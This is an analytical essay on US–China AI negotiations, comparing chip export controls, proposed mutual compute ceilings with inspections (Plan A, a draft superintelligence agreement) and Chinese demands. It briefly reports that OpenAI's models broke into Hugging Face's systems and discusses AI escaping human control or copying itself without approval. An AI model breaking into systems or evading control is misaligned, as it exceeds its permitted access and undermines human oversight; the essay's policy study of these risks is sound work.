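The Chip Security Act would hardly limit a president's choices and might make it easier to sell a fixed number of chips, because officials could better check where they went. The industry objects that tracking makes American products look untrustworthy. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the March version is too weak, because it gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require tracking and allows periodic inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for.

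The bills may still fail. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. But resistance in Congress has grown since the Megaspeed affair, and Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported on 24 November that tighter controls might have enough votes to override a veto.

Laws like these would strengthen Washington's position in one way, because Beijing gains little by pressing a president for something he can't give. But they would also make it harder to accept a good offer. If Beijing offered to stop its companies from publishing dangerous models in return for Blackwell chips, the president would have to go back to Congress before accepting. Mallaby's "sweetener" would be limited to older chips like the H200, which Chinese customs officials have already turned away.

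### Would a wider gap bring Beijing to the table?

McGuire's plan assumes that a weaker China would be more willing to accept limits, and he cites the Cold War as support. He says American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Within nine months, the two countries had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests except underground. The Soviet Union was the weaker side when it signed, far behind the United States in nuclear weapons.

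But McGuire credits the crisis for these agreements, and the American lead began long before it. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. When it proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, the Soviet Union refused and went on to build its own bomb. McGuire's history therefore better fits the option of waiting for an AI disaster that frightens both governments. He rejects that option because it bets American security on a catastrophe.

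The kind of agreement matters too. The hotline and the test ban did not stop the Soviet Union from catching up, because it could continue testing underground and build more missiles. It accepted ceilings on missiles only in 1972, when it had more launchers than the United States. If China behaved similarly, it would agree to crisis hotlines or shared safety tests while behind, but refuse to limit its own models until it had nearly caught up. McGuire expects nearly the opposite. The Chinese strategists he cites also believe that the Soviet Union's arms control concessions contributed to its decline, so more pressure might make Beijing even less willing to concede.

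McGuire answers that Beijing's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it can catch up, and that Washington can change that belief. Chinese AI companies still depend heavily on American computing power, whereas the Soviet Union could build missiles in its own factories whatever Washington did. If Beijing became convinced that the gap would keep growing, it would expect waiting to weaken its position and might prefer to negotiate early.

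CSIS argues that chip controls have pushed China to speed up its efforts to become self-sufficient in chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls and that these programmes have not produced a serious competitor. Both can be right. The programmes may be old and disappointing, but Beijing keeps spending tens of billions of dollars on them, which suggests it still hopes to catch up.

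China could also respond to pressure by withholding things the United States needs, as it did with rare earths in 2025. McGuire doesn't discuss this risk in his plan for the summit, although the threat of losing magnets has already led Washington to relax some controls. His plan therefore requires the United States to endure Chinese retaliation long enough to build a much larger lead.

It also requires Washington to make concessions once the United States is ahead. The agreement McGuire thinks would attract Beijing includes limits on American AI. A president with a two-year lead might see no reason to accept those limits, especially if pressure had just worked well. Chinese leaders could foresee this and would then have another reason to keep building instead of waiting for a fair offer.

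McGuire can still defend maximum pressure even if it never gets Beijing to negotiate, because the United States would at least have a larger lead. He thinks giving China American chips in exchange for promises is worse, because China would be a stronger rival if it then broke them. This is a good argument for someone who worries most about China itself, but it doesn't address Mallaby's objection that a longer lead would only delay dangerous open-weight models.

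## The case for limiting what both countries build

McGuire and Mallaby disagree about whether Washington should offer China more chips, but both treat access to chips as what Washington has to offer. Others want each country to limit its own AI development on the condition that the other does the same. They worry that an American company could lose control of a very capable model as easily as a Chinese company could, in which case a longer American lead would not remove the danger.

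Restraint by one country alone would not last long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind when the leader stops, and finds that it needs 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower makes most of its early progress by copying the leader, and there is less to copy once the leader stops. In both estimates, the leader loses its lead within a year unless the follower also stops.

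### Plan A

Plan A is the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Larsen and colleagues published in July 2026. The scenario starts with the world on course to build superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task) in 2030. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race towards it. They pause in 2035, when the best models match top human experts, and restart in 2040.

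The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. It assumes that American leaders choose wisely but that China follows its own interests and cheats when it would gain by cheating, so the deal has to work between governments that don't trust each other. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that China might still accept because its leaders have their own fears about AI and are losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

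The two governments would begin by taking joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the governments could order both to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. Each country would also declare the compute it already has. Inspectors would count the chips and use sales records and the power demand of large data centres to find any that a government left out. The project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

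The chips would then move to licensed data centres, called whitesites, which auditors from the other country could enter. Companies could train models only at these sites, and monitoring equipment would show both governments what the chips were doing. Engineers would need a year or two to get that equipment ready.

The plan assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5% of its chips and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The project calculates that this would take more than ten years to give China a decisive advantage. That is one reason for restarting in 2040. Another is that arms agreements tend to break down. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in 2026.

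Before 2035, Plan A is less of a slowdown than it sounds. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training and selling models, which people everywhere can use, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, describes a scenario in which the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans still do paid work by the mid-2030s.

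Growth that fast could upset the balance between the countries even if their models were equally good. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would be about nine times as large after ten years. Plan A therefore also confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that both countries monitor. Letting a main rival inspect its fastest-growing industries as well as its data centres would be a far larger concession for each government than anything in SALT.

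A cap on compute also does not stop researchers from learning to do more with the same chips. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that someone would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research. Plan A includes measures to slow such research but also requires companies to make their ideas public. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy would not protect the deal, because both governments would still learn of the algorithm and each could run it without the other knowing.

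### The draft superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The agreement they drafted in November 2025 is stricter than Plan A. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations chips perform.

| Total training compute | Rule |
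|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |

DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so no company could legally train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

As in Plan A, the two governments would find existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the upper threshold but less than three weeks to reach the lower one. The chip limit would therefore help much more to enforce the ban than the approval rule.

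The draft also prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This ban addresses the worry about algorithms more directly than Plan A does, but governments would have to police ideas through interviews and whistleblowers.

Export controls would remain under this agreement, but the United States and China would use them together to keep chips from other countries that might build superintelligence. The two would run the agreement through an executive council. Countries that joined could receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues think the rest of the world must be included because, if only the two leaders stopped, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

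They admit that the agreement would give up the American lead, perhaps for decades. They accept this because nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence (make it pursue the goals its developers intend), and because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. The AI Futures Project would let development continue until 2035, mainly because it hopes to use human-level models, confined to guarded data centres, to do much of the alignment research.

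Neither design is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that Plan A's writers individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their own analysis gives such an agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. He objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

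Others suggest smaller steps that would leave the option open. The Center for American Progress wanted American and Chinese officials to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development during their September 2026 talks. The Institute for Progress recommends that the two governments draft joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them.

### Amodei's conditions for slowing down

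Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI to advance more slowly but would keep the United States ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons for slowing down: AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. He proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then having democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed. He would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and the United States can verify what they do.

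In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) highlights Amodei's argument that, without such coordination, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei fears that if China went ahead, it would take the safety risks that American companies avoid, or use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, but McGuire puts the American lead at about eight months. To get that much time, the United States would need either a Chinese slowdown or a longer lead. Amodei asks Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking tools, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

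In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again combines cooperation on safety with "holding the line on export controls". He welcomes the new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The limits he proposes in detail are for American legislation, and include speed limits meant to prevent AI from taking over all the work of building its successors.

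Amodei offers China slower American progress but no chips. This is a weak offer for Beijing, because under his own rule the United States would slow down only as far as it could without losing its lead.

### Restraint and access compared

A capability limit and access denial can both slow Chinese AI, but they differ in almost every other way. Granting access is a separate step because some of its effects are permanent, even if Washington later stops issuing licences.

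| | Capability limit on both countries | Denying China access | Granting China access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Developers in both, usually more in the leading country | Chinese developers, and American firms that lose sales | The United States, through a smaller lead |
| Can the government reverse it? | Mostly: training can resume, but inspectors can't forget what they saw | Yes, by issuing licences | Not for chips already delivered; yes for cloud access |
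| Does it lower shared risk? | Yes, if both comply | Only indirectly | No, unless China accepts safety terms in return |
| Does it work without the other side's consent? | No | Yes, though China can smuggle chips or make its own | No, since Beijing can refuse the chips |
| What happens to the balance if talks fail? | Both resume, perhaps with the follower closer | The gap probably grows while the controls hold | China keeps the chips it has received |

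The main weakness of a capability limit is that both countries must agree to it, whereas Washington can deny access on its own. In Gan's model, both countries gain from mutual restraint because they avoid some risk and save development costs. But if each expects the other to race, racing is still the rational choice for both.

But acting alone is also dangerous. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to building human-level systems. Chinese leaders might see a growing American lead as a reason to act before they lose the chance. If so, comparing chip stocks understates what could go wrong when talks fail.

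Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, yet when he discusses China he assumes that AI would obey whichever government owned it. Both dangers could be real, but addressing them requires different policies. If the main danger is a model that nobody controls, denying chips to China does not reduce the danger from American models. If the main danger is Chinese military use of AI, a joint ceiling would limit the United States' ability to defend itself.

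Access denial can also help with the first danger if Washington uses the time it gains. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes one argument for strict controls, which is that the United States can risk slowing its own AI development only if China slows down in parallel. The benefit depends on American companies slowing down once they are further ahead.

### Ten units against one

Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 1, which is roughly in line with current forecasts. Rhodium Group expects the compute gap in 2027 to be about 7 to 1 if Washington takes a transactional approach to China, and 12 to 1 if it enforces strict controls.

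| Arrangement | United States | China | Gap | Ratio | Compute each gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 to 1 | None |
| Equal ceiling of 5, at first | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 to 1 | US 5, China 0 |
| Equal ceiling of 5, after China reaches it | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 to 1 | US 5, China 0 |
| Equal cut of half | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10 to 1 | US 5, China 0.5 |
| Access to 1 extra unit | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 to 1 | None |
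| Access to 1 unit taken from American users | 9 | 2 | 7 | 4.5 to 1 | US 1, China 0 |

The ceiling takes away none of China's existing compute, but it would prevent China from ever going above 5. The equal cut takes the same share from each country and leaves the ratio unchanged, but the United States gives up ten times as much compute. A grant of access reduces American compute only if chip factories can't make the extra unit and have to divert it from American customers.

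Selling one extra unit and accepting the ceiling immediately reduce the ratio of American to Chinese compute by the same amount, but the ceiling reduces the gap much more. The better measure of the American position depends on what the compute is for. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, so the relative pace depends on the square root of the ratio. At equal capability, a tenfold advantage in compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast, and a fivefold advantage makes it about 2.2 times as fast. The number of units matters more directly for serving customers or running copies of a model in the economy.

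Neither measure includes the risk that both countries share. The ceiling and the cut both shrink the world's largest AI programme from 10 units to 5, while the sale leaves it at 10 and enlarges the second-largest. An official who worries about losing control of AI would prefer the ceiling, even though the United States gives up less under the sale.

The real proposals limit what companies train, and a country could own more chips than it uses for training. The draft superintelligence agreement sets its threshold below the amount of training compute DeepSeek has already used. In the example, that would resemble a training ceiling of 0.5 units. The United States would give up 9.5 units of training compute and China 0.5, which would immediately eliminate the American advantage in training.

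### Who gives up more

American critics object that such limits would mostly constrain the United States. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that AI regulation, particularly the kind China proposes, is likely to disadvantage the United States disproportionately, and that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop others from enforcing the obligations. If China did the same here, American companies would obey the limits because US courts enforced them, while China would secretly exceed them.

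As the example shows, the objection holds even if nobody cheats. An equal cut is the easiest version to defend in Washington because it would protect the American lead. It is also one of the hardest for Beijing to accept, because it would leave China with a tenth of American compute for as long as it lasted, and Goldstein and Salib expect Beijing to refuse that kind of second place. Equal ceilings caused less trouble at Vladivostok in 1974 because the two nuclear forces were already roughly equal.

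Chip access might narrow this difference, because it could compensate China for accepting a lower ceiling than the American one. It could not compensate the United States, which already has the chips. Washington would then give up less of its own compute and grant licences in return for the unequal terms. The two sides also accepted unequal numbers in SALT I, but here the side with the higher ceiling would compensate the other.

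To benefit both sides, Plan A lets people in every country use the new models and gives other governments data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. This gives smaller countries a good reason to join, but it does less for the United States, whose companies expect to build the best models and collect most of the profits anyway. The benefits would make up for the United States losing its lead only if development under the agreement were much safer than racing.

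Whether the leading country should give up compute depends on how much it would benefit from lower risk. Gan takes his main figures from the AI Futures Project, which puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% if companies move at full speed, taking 18 months to go from automating AI engineering to building AI that surpasses the best human scientists. The project puts it at about 40% if outside assessors estimate the risk of each company's work and the government caps that risk. These figures are judgements about a scenario rather than measurements, and Gan also tests a starting figure of 25%. At any of these levels, it would be reasonable to give up half the country's compute in exchange for a large reduction in risk. An official who thought the danger was closer to 1% would see this as helping China for little in return.

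As the leader, the United States also has a reason to limit itself. It will probably reach dangerous capabilities first, so much of the early risk comes from its own companies. Even if a ceiling at first bound only the United States, it would reduce that risk, provided China did not take the lead.

### Combining limits with access

A mixed deal would pair limits on both countries with easier access for China. Goldstein and Salib's proposal to exchange throttling for pacing comes close. Mallaby would also ease access, but the agreement he wants on dangerous models need not slow either country's development.

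Combining a limit on compute with a grant of compute to China can easily cancel the limit. Suppose the United States has 10 units and China has 1, both cut their compute by half, and Washington then grants China one unit. The United States ends with 5 units and China with 1.5, which is 50% more than China started with. The ratio between them falls from 10:1 to about 3.3:1. If Chinese companies used the extra unit for training, the deal would slow American AI and speed up China's.

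To avoid this, the agreement would have to limit training directly and reserve the new compute for running existing models. Washington could supply inference chips like the H20 or rent China the compute through the cloud, and Plan A's whitesites would let auditors see what the chips were doing. China would still gain economically.

The timing would also be difficult, because China would benefit from chips as soon as they arrived, while the United States would benefit from Chinese restraint only as long as it continued. Washington could release the chips in instalments, each one after inspectors confirmed that China was complying. But Beijing has already turned away H200s it was free to buy, so it may ask for chipmaking tools instead. Those would be riskier to offer, because China could go on making chips with them for years after a deal collapsed.

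## What Beijing asks for and what it refuses

Most American plans for a deal assume, correctly, that China wants chips and will not accept second place, but Beijing has other demands and refusals as well. Chinese officials mostly state principles and seldom propose specific terms, which Chinese scholars have more freedom to do.

### Wu Xinbo's grand bargain

Wu Xinbo directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai. In *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China* (*Foreign Affairs*, December 2025), he sets out what each country would do. His terms cover the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face strict export restrictions.

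| Subject | China would | The United States would |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Buy more American goods | Loosen export controls aimed at China and take civilian companies such as Huawei off the Entity List |
| Technology | Hold back its own limits on exports of rare earths and critical minerals | Reduce its ban on technology sales |
| Investment | Invest in American factories and open its service industries | Remove obstacles to Chinese investment and ease limits on American investment in China |
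| South China Sea | Clarify its claims and stop using military superiority to expand control | Intervene less |
| Taiwan | Curtail military activity around the island | Press Taiwan not to move towards independence |
| World institutions | Take on more of the costs of keeping order | Discuss changing voting shares in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank |

Wu would start with economic questions and use the trust built there to address security and institutions. The US would therefore loosen its chip controls in the first stage, in return for purchases and minerals, before the two sides had settled anything about Taiwan. That first stage could work as a barter even if the later stages never happened.

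The deal would be uneven, however. China could stop buying soybeans or granting mineral licences at any time. Wu counts Huawei as a civilian company, but it is also China's leading designer of AI chips, and its place on the Entity List keeps it from using foreign factories that rely on American technology. If Washington removed Huawei from the list and no other rule prevented it, the company could have better chips made abroad, and it would keep what it learned even if the deal later collapsed.

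AI itself hardly comes up. Wu lists it with nuclear weapons, space and cyber threats as a subject for regular talks, but he offers no limit on Chinese models. American negotiators who wanted Mallaby's pact on dangerous models would have to add it to the bargain and offer a separate concession in return.

### Coercion, equal rights and human control

Chinese officials reject the chip controls in principle. On 17 November 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new American rule on renting chips abroad coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", which means applying American law to business in other countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). He also said that Washington had stretched the concept of national security too far and gone against understandings between the two governments. Beijing's own rare-earth rules of October 2025 would have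 reached foreign companies in much the same way, so its objection to long-arm rules may be more negotiable than it sounds.

The complaint rests on a claim about rights. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It also opposes using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains. If one accepts that claim, the chip controls are an injustice that Washington should correct, and Beijing owes nothing for their removal. This makes it awkward for Chinese officials to say what they would offer in return, even when they might be willing to offer something.

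Beijing also wants a say in the rules. In September 2026 a reporter asked Guo whether talks between the two countries would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He replied that the United Nations should be the main channel and that the system should be fair and equitable, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent, by contrast, had said in May that he wanted to put American best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world", according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at Fudan University's AI governance centre. The article interprets this as an attempt to win a contest over norms.

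Beijing presents itself as the country that will help poorer ones develop their own AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. Chinese state media and commentators concluded that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. Bessent, however, believes China came to talk because the United States is ahead. Each side can therefore see the talks as evidence of its own strength, so neither has much reason to concede first.

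On safety, Beijing's official language sounds closer to Washington's. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should prevent AI risks and make sure AI always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026). Bessent's main aim, keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, fits easily within that goal.

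Beijing has rejected American calls to slow AI development, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). It did so even though China's minister of state security published an essay in September 2026 that named six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Beijing may consider falling behind a greater danger than that threat.

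### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In the statements they issued at the time, each complained about the other. This makes the meeting look less lopsided than it does in the American account, in which technical experts faced diplomats who wanted the chip controls lifted. China's foreign ministry said that both sides saw risks as well as opportunities in AI, repeated that the UN should be the main channel, and recorded a stern protest against American restrictions. The White House called the talks candid and constructive and said the American side had raised China's misuse of AI.

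The Fudan University article gives a milder version, in which the two sides exchanged views on technological risks, global governance and "other respective concerns". It does not mention chips at that point.

McGuire treats Geneva as evidence that Beijing uses safety talks to get technology. But a Chinese diplomat who sincerely believed in an equal right to develop AI would also have raised the export controls, because in that view they are part of how the world governs AI. The meeting is therefore consistent with both explanations. Beijing later agreed to two modest steps, the nuclear statement and the AI incident channel, without getting the controls lifted, and that is more informative than the meeting.

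After Trump returned to office in 2025, the two governments never scheduled the planned second round of AI talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng instead discussed AI with Bessent during trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Because the same officials now handle tariffs and AI, they can more easily trade concessions on one for gains on the other, but they are probably not the best people to compare tests for dangerous models.

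### Limits that would preserve a gap

A freeze would hurt the follower more than the leader, because the follower would lose its chance to catch up. McGuire argues that how much this matters to Beijing depends on whether it thinks it can close the gap. *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, by Kelly and Hirson of the Asia Society, describes China's leaders as increasingly confident that they can break the American hold on advanced chips within several years. Leaders who believe this will refuse a freeze even if they are wrong.

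Inspections would also hurt the follower more. Former American officials argue that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), so Beijing has good reason to say little in them. If inspectors found that Chinese developers depended on one type of smuggled chip, for instance, Washington would know which supply to cut.

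China has faced this choice before with nuclear weapons. In 1963 it denounced the treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground as a fraud meant to protect the existing powers' monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the following year. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power, and signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, about two months after its last test. When the first Trump administration pressed Beijing to join American and Russian arms talks, Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said in July 2020 that China would be happy to take part if the United States came down to China's level.

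These decisions suggest that Beijing objects mainly to limits that come before it has what it needs. For the same reason, it would probably prefer an equal ceiling on compute to an equal cut. But the nuclear record also shows that a country can refuse a treaty without joining an arms race. For decades China kept a far smaller arsenal than the United States or the Soviet Union, because a few surviving warheads were enough to deter an attack. It is hard to say how much compute would be enough in AI, because a country can keep finding uses for more.

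McGuire relies on Chinese military strategists for a harsher view, in which arms control is a "struggle" and Soviet concessions hastened the Soviet Union's decline. The word "struggle" proves little by itself, because Communist Party leaders use it routinely, including about corruption and pollution. The point about concessions has some basis in history. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, which a strategist could easily cite as a warning against unequal cuts.

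China's leaders may not draw the same lesson. In a speech from January 2013, which the party journal *Qiushi* published in 2019, Xi blamed the Soviet collapse mainly on the loss of ideological control. He said the Soviet party had let people repudiate its history and had lost its hold on its own organisations and the army. If Beijing cares most about that lesson, it might accept unequal numbers that left the party's control intact but refuse inspections that seemed to weaken that control.

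### Who in China wants what

Chinese internet companies want American chips. By May 2026 Washington had approved H200 purchases by about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report that the Fudan University researchers cite. Kelly and Hirson agree that Chinese technology companies still need certain American chips to keep up, even as Beijing works to replace those chips.

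The Fudan University researchers would accept American chips as ordinary trade but object to the conditions. Under the January 2026 rules, part of the revenue goes to the US government, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing, which the researchers say raises fears of tampering and hidden back doors. They also say that accepting the terms could amount to recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. They think China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. They call the chip issue the test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks that is easiest to verify. Americans who favour a chips-for-safety deal would want to test Beijing's sincerity first, by its safety commitments.

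Supporters of self-reliance would rather do without American chips. The new Five-Year Plan favors their position, and Chinese chips already made up more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times expect that further American curbs would only speed up the shift to Chinese chips. Customs officials' refusal to admit the H200 suggests that supporters of self-reliance had more influence than their opponents in 2026.

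This division weakens the American offer. The companies that want the chips most can pay for them, but they can't grant rare-earth licences or promise that other companies will withhold dangerous models. The state can do both, but it wants the chips less.

Some Chinese scientists see AI as a danger to everyone. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and other Chinese researchers met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a statement proposing red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. If governments enforced it, that rule would limit AI capabilities in both the United States and China. The Fudan University researchers do not go that far, but they want the two countries to keep terrorists and criminals from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which they say is in both countries'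 national security interest. Neither group makes its concern about these risks conditional on getting American chips, but neither can commit the Chinese government to anything.

### What a swap could cover

In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side could gain by striking first. Xi applies the term to the whole US–China relationship. Xinhua's *China, US agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) reports that he and Trump agreed at the White House in September 2026 to build a relationship of strategic stability based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". The White House's summary of the May summit had mentioned only fairness and reciprocity.

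Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts of the May summit. Wang Yi's version of stability included respect for China's "core interests" and its path of development, and it rested on three older joint communiqués that deal largely with Taiwan. The White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan. *Pacific Dialogue*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes the aim as avoiding war while China continues to advance economically and technologically. Stability of this kind would restrain how the two countries treat each other without limiting what they build.

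| What Beijing asks for | Could a swap of assets meet it? |
|---|---|
| Chips, chipmaking tools and removal of companies from the Entity List | Yes, in return for minerals, purchases or safety commitments |
| Chip sales without a revenue share or American testing | Partly; Washington could give up the money more easily than the checks |
| An end to long-arm rules | Partly; each government can suspend particular rules in return for the other's |
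| Help with AI for poorer countries | Partly; both could contribute, but they also compete for influence there |
| The UN as the main channel for AI rules | No; Washington could agree to it, but it would be sharing authority |
| Respect as an equal power | No; this concerns status |
| American restraint over Taiwan | No |

Washington gives up little by offering some recognition through state visits and agreed phrases, and this may help Xi accept a deal with fewer chips than he wanted. But an agreed phrase binds a later president even less than a licence does. Kelly and Hirson think Beijing has little reason to risk major concessions while it can't tell what American policy will be after Trump.

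Taiwan is a different kind of problem because its people are not an American asset to trade, and its factories make most of the advanced chips on which the American lead depends. A concession that put Taiwan under Beijing's influence could therefore deprive Washington of the advantage it was trying to trade. A dispute over Taiwan could still disrupt a deal that left it out. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the United States must handle the issue properly to avoid serious upheaval in relations. In December 2025 Washington announced an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan, the largest so far. Another such package could lead Beijing to stop granting rare-earth licences, even if Washington had kept every promise about chips.

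## Whether assets this different can be balanced

Some of what Beijing asks for could be part of a swap, but the two governments would still have to agree on how much of one asset to trade for another. Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, think arms control is the wrong model for AI altogether (*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, 2026).

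They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, while AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over what goes into it: compute, chip factories, talent and energy. One model can draft a contract, write phishing emails and help design a protein on the same day, and an inspector would see no change in the country's assets. They therefore call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of this part of the article, based on a conversation with one of the two, and they edited it.

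They want Washington to use the inputs it controls instead of seeking balance, by denying China chips, tools, cloud access, software and talent without asking for Beijing's cooperation. They also distrust sharing technology in return for good behaviour. President Eisenhower proposed his Atoms for Peace programme in 1953 to spread civilian nuclear technology, and some of the equipment and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. Mallaby's plan to supply AI to countries that accept safety rules runs the same risk.

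Dodge and Hochberg's argument is more convincing against ceilings than against trade, because countries can buy magnets without treating them as weapons. It is also hard to reconcile with their own advice. They write that computing time, model weights, talent and electricity are poorly suited to inspections or ceilings, yet they want strict controls on nearly all of the technology, including chips already abroad. To enforce those controls, officials would have to find and count the chips.

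The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's other forces, because nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses. AI is used throughout the military and the economy, so an inspection thorough enough to check a limit would expose secrets in both. This wide use also makes AI assets hard to value, because a concession affects carmakers, hospitals and the military at once.

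### How the assets differ

A stock is a quantity a country holds, such as a million chips, and a flow is an amount that arrives over time, such as a monthly shipment of magnets. The table compares seven assets by whether they are stocks or flows and by other properties that affect a trade.

| Asset | Stock or flow | Does use consume it? | Can the giver take it back? | Who controls it | Useful for | Can a country hand it over? |
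|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Stock | Slowly, over several years | Only if rented | Firms, under export licences | Mainly AI | Yes, by sale or rental |
| Models | Stock of weights; flow of access | No, and copies cost almost nothing | Access yes, weights no | Firms | Whole economy | Yes, as weights or metered access |
| Electricity | Flow | Yes, at once | Nothing to take back | In China, mostly state companies | Whole economy | No, only equipment or the computing it powers |
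| Factories | Stock that produces a flow of goods | Slowly | Future exports yes, plants abroad rarely | Private and state firms | Whole economy | The goods yes, the factories only through investment abroad |
| Minerals | Flow from mines and refineries | Yes, in manufacturing | Future shipments only | Firms, under state licences | Whole economy, including weapons | Yes, shipment by shipment |
| Data | Growing stock | No, and copies cost almost nothing | No | Firms and governments | AI and much else | Yes, unless privacy or security laws forbid it |
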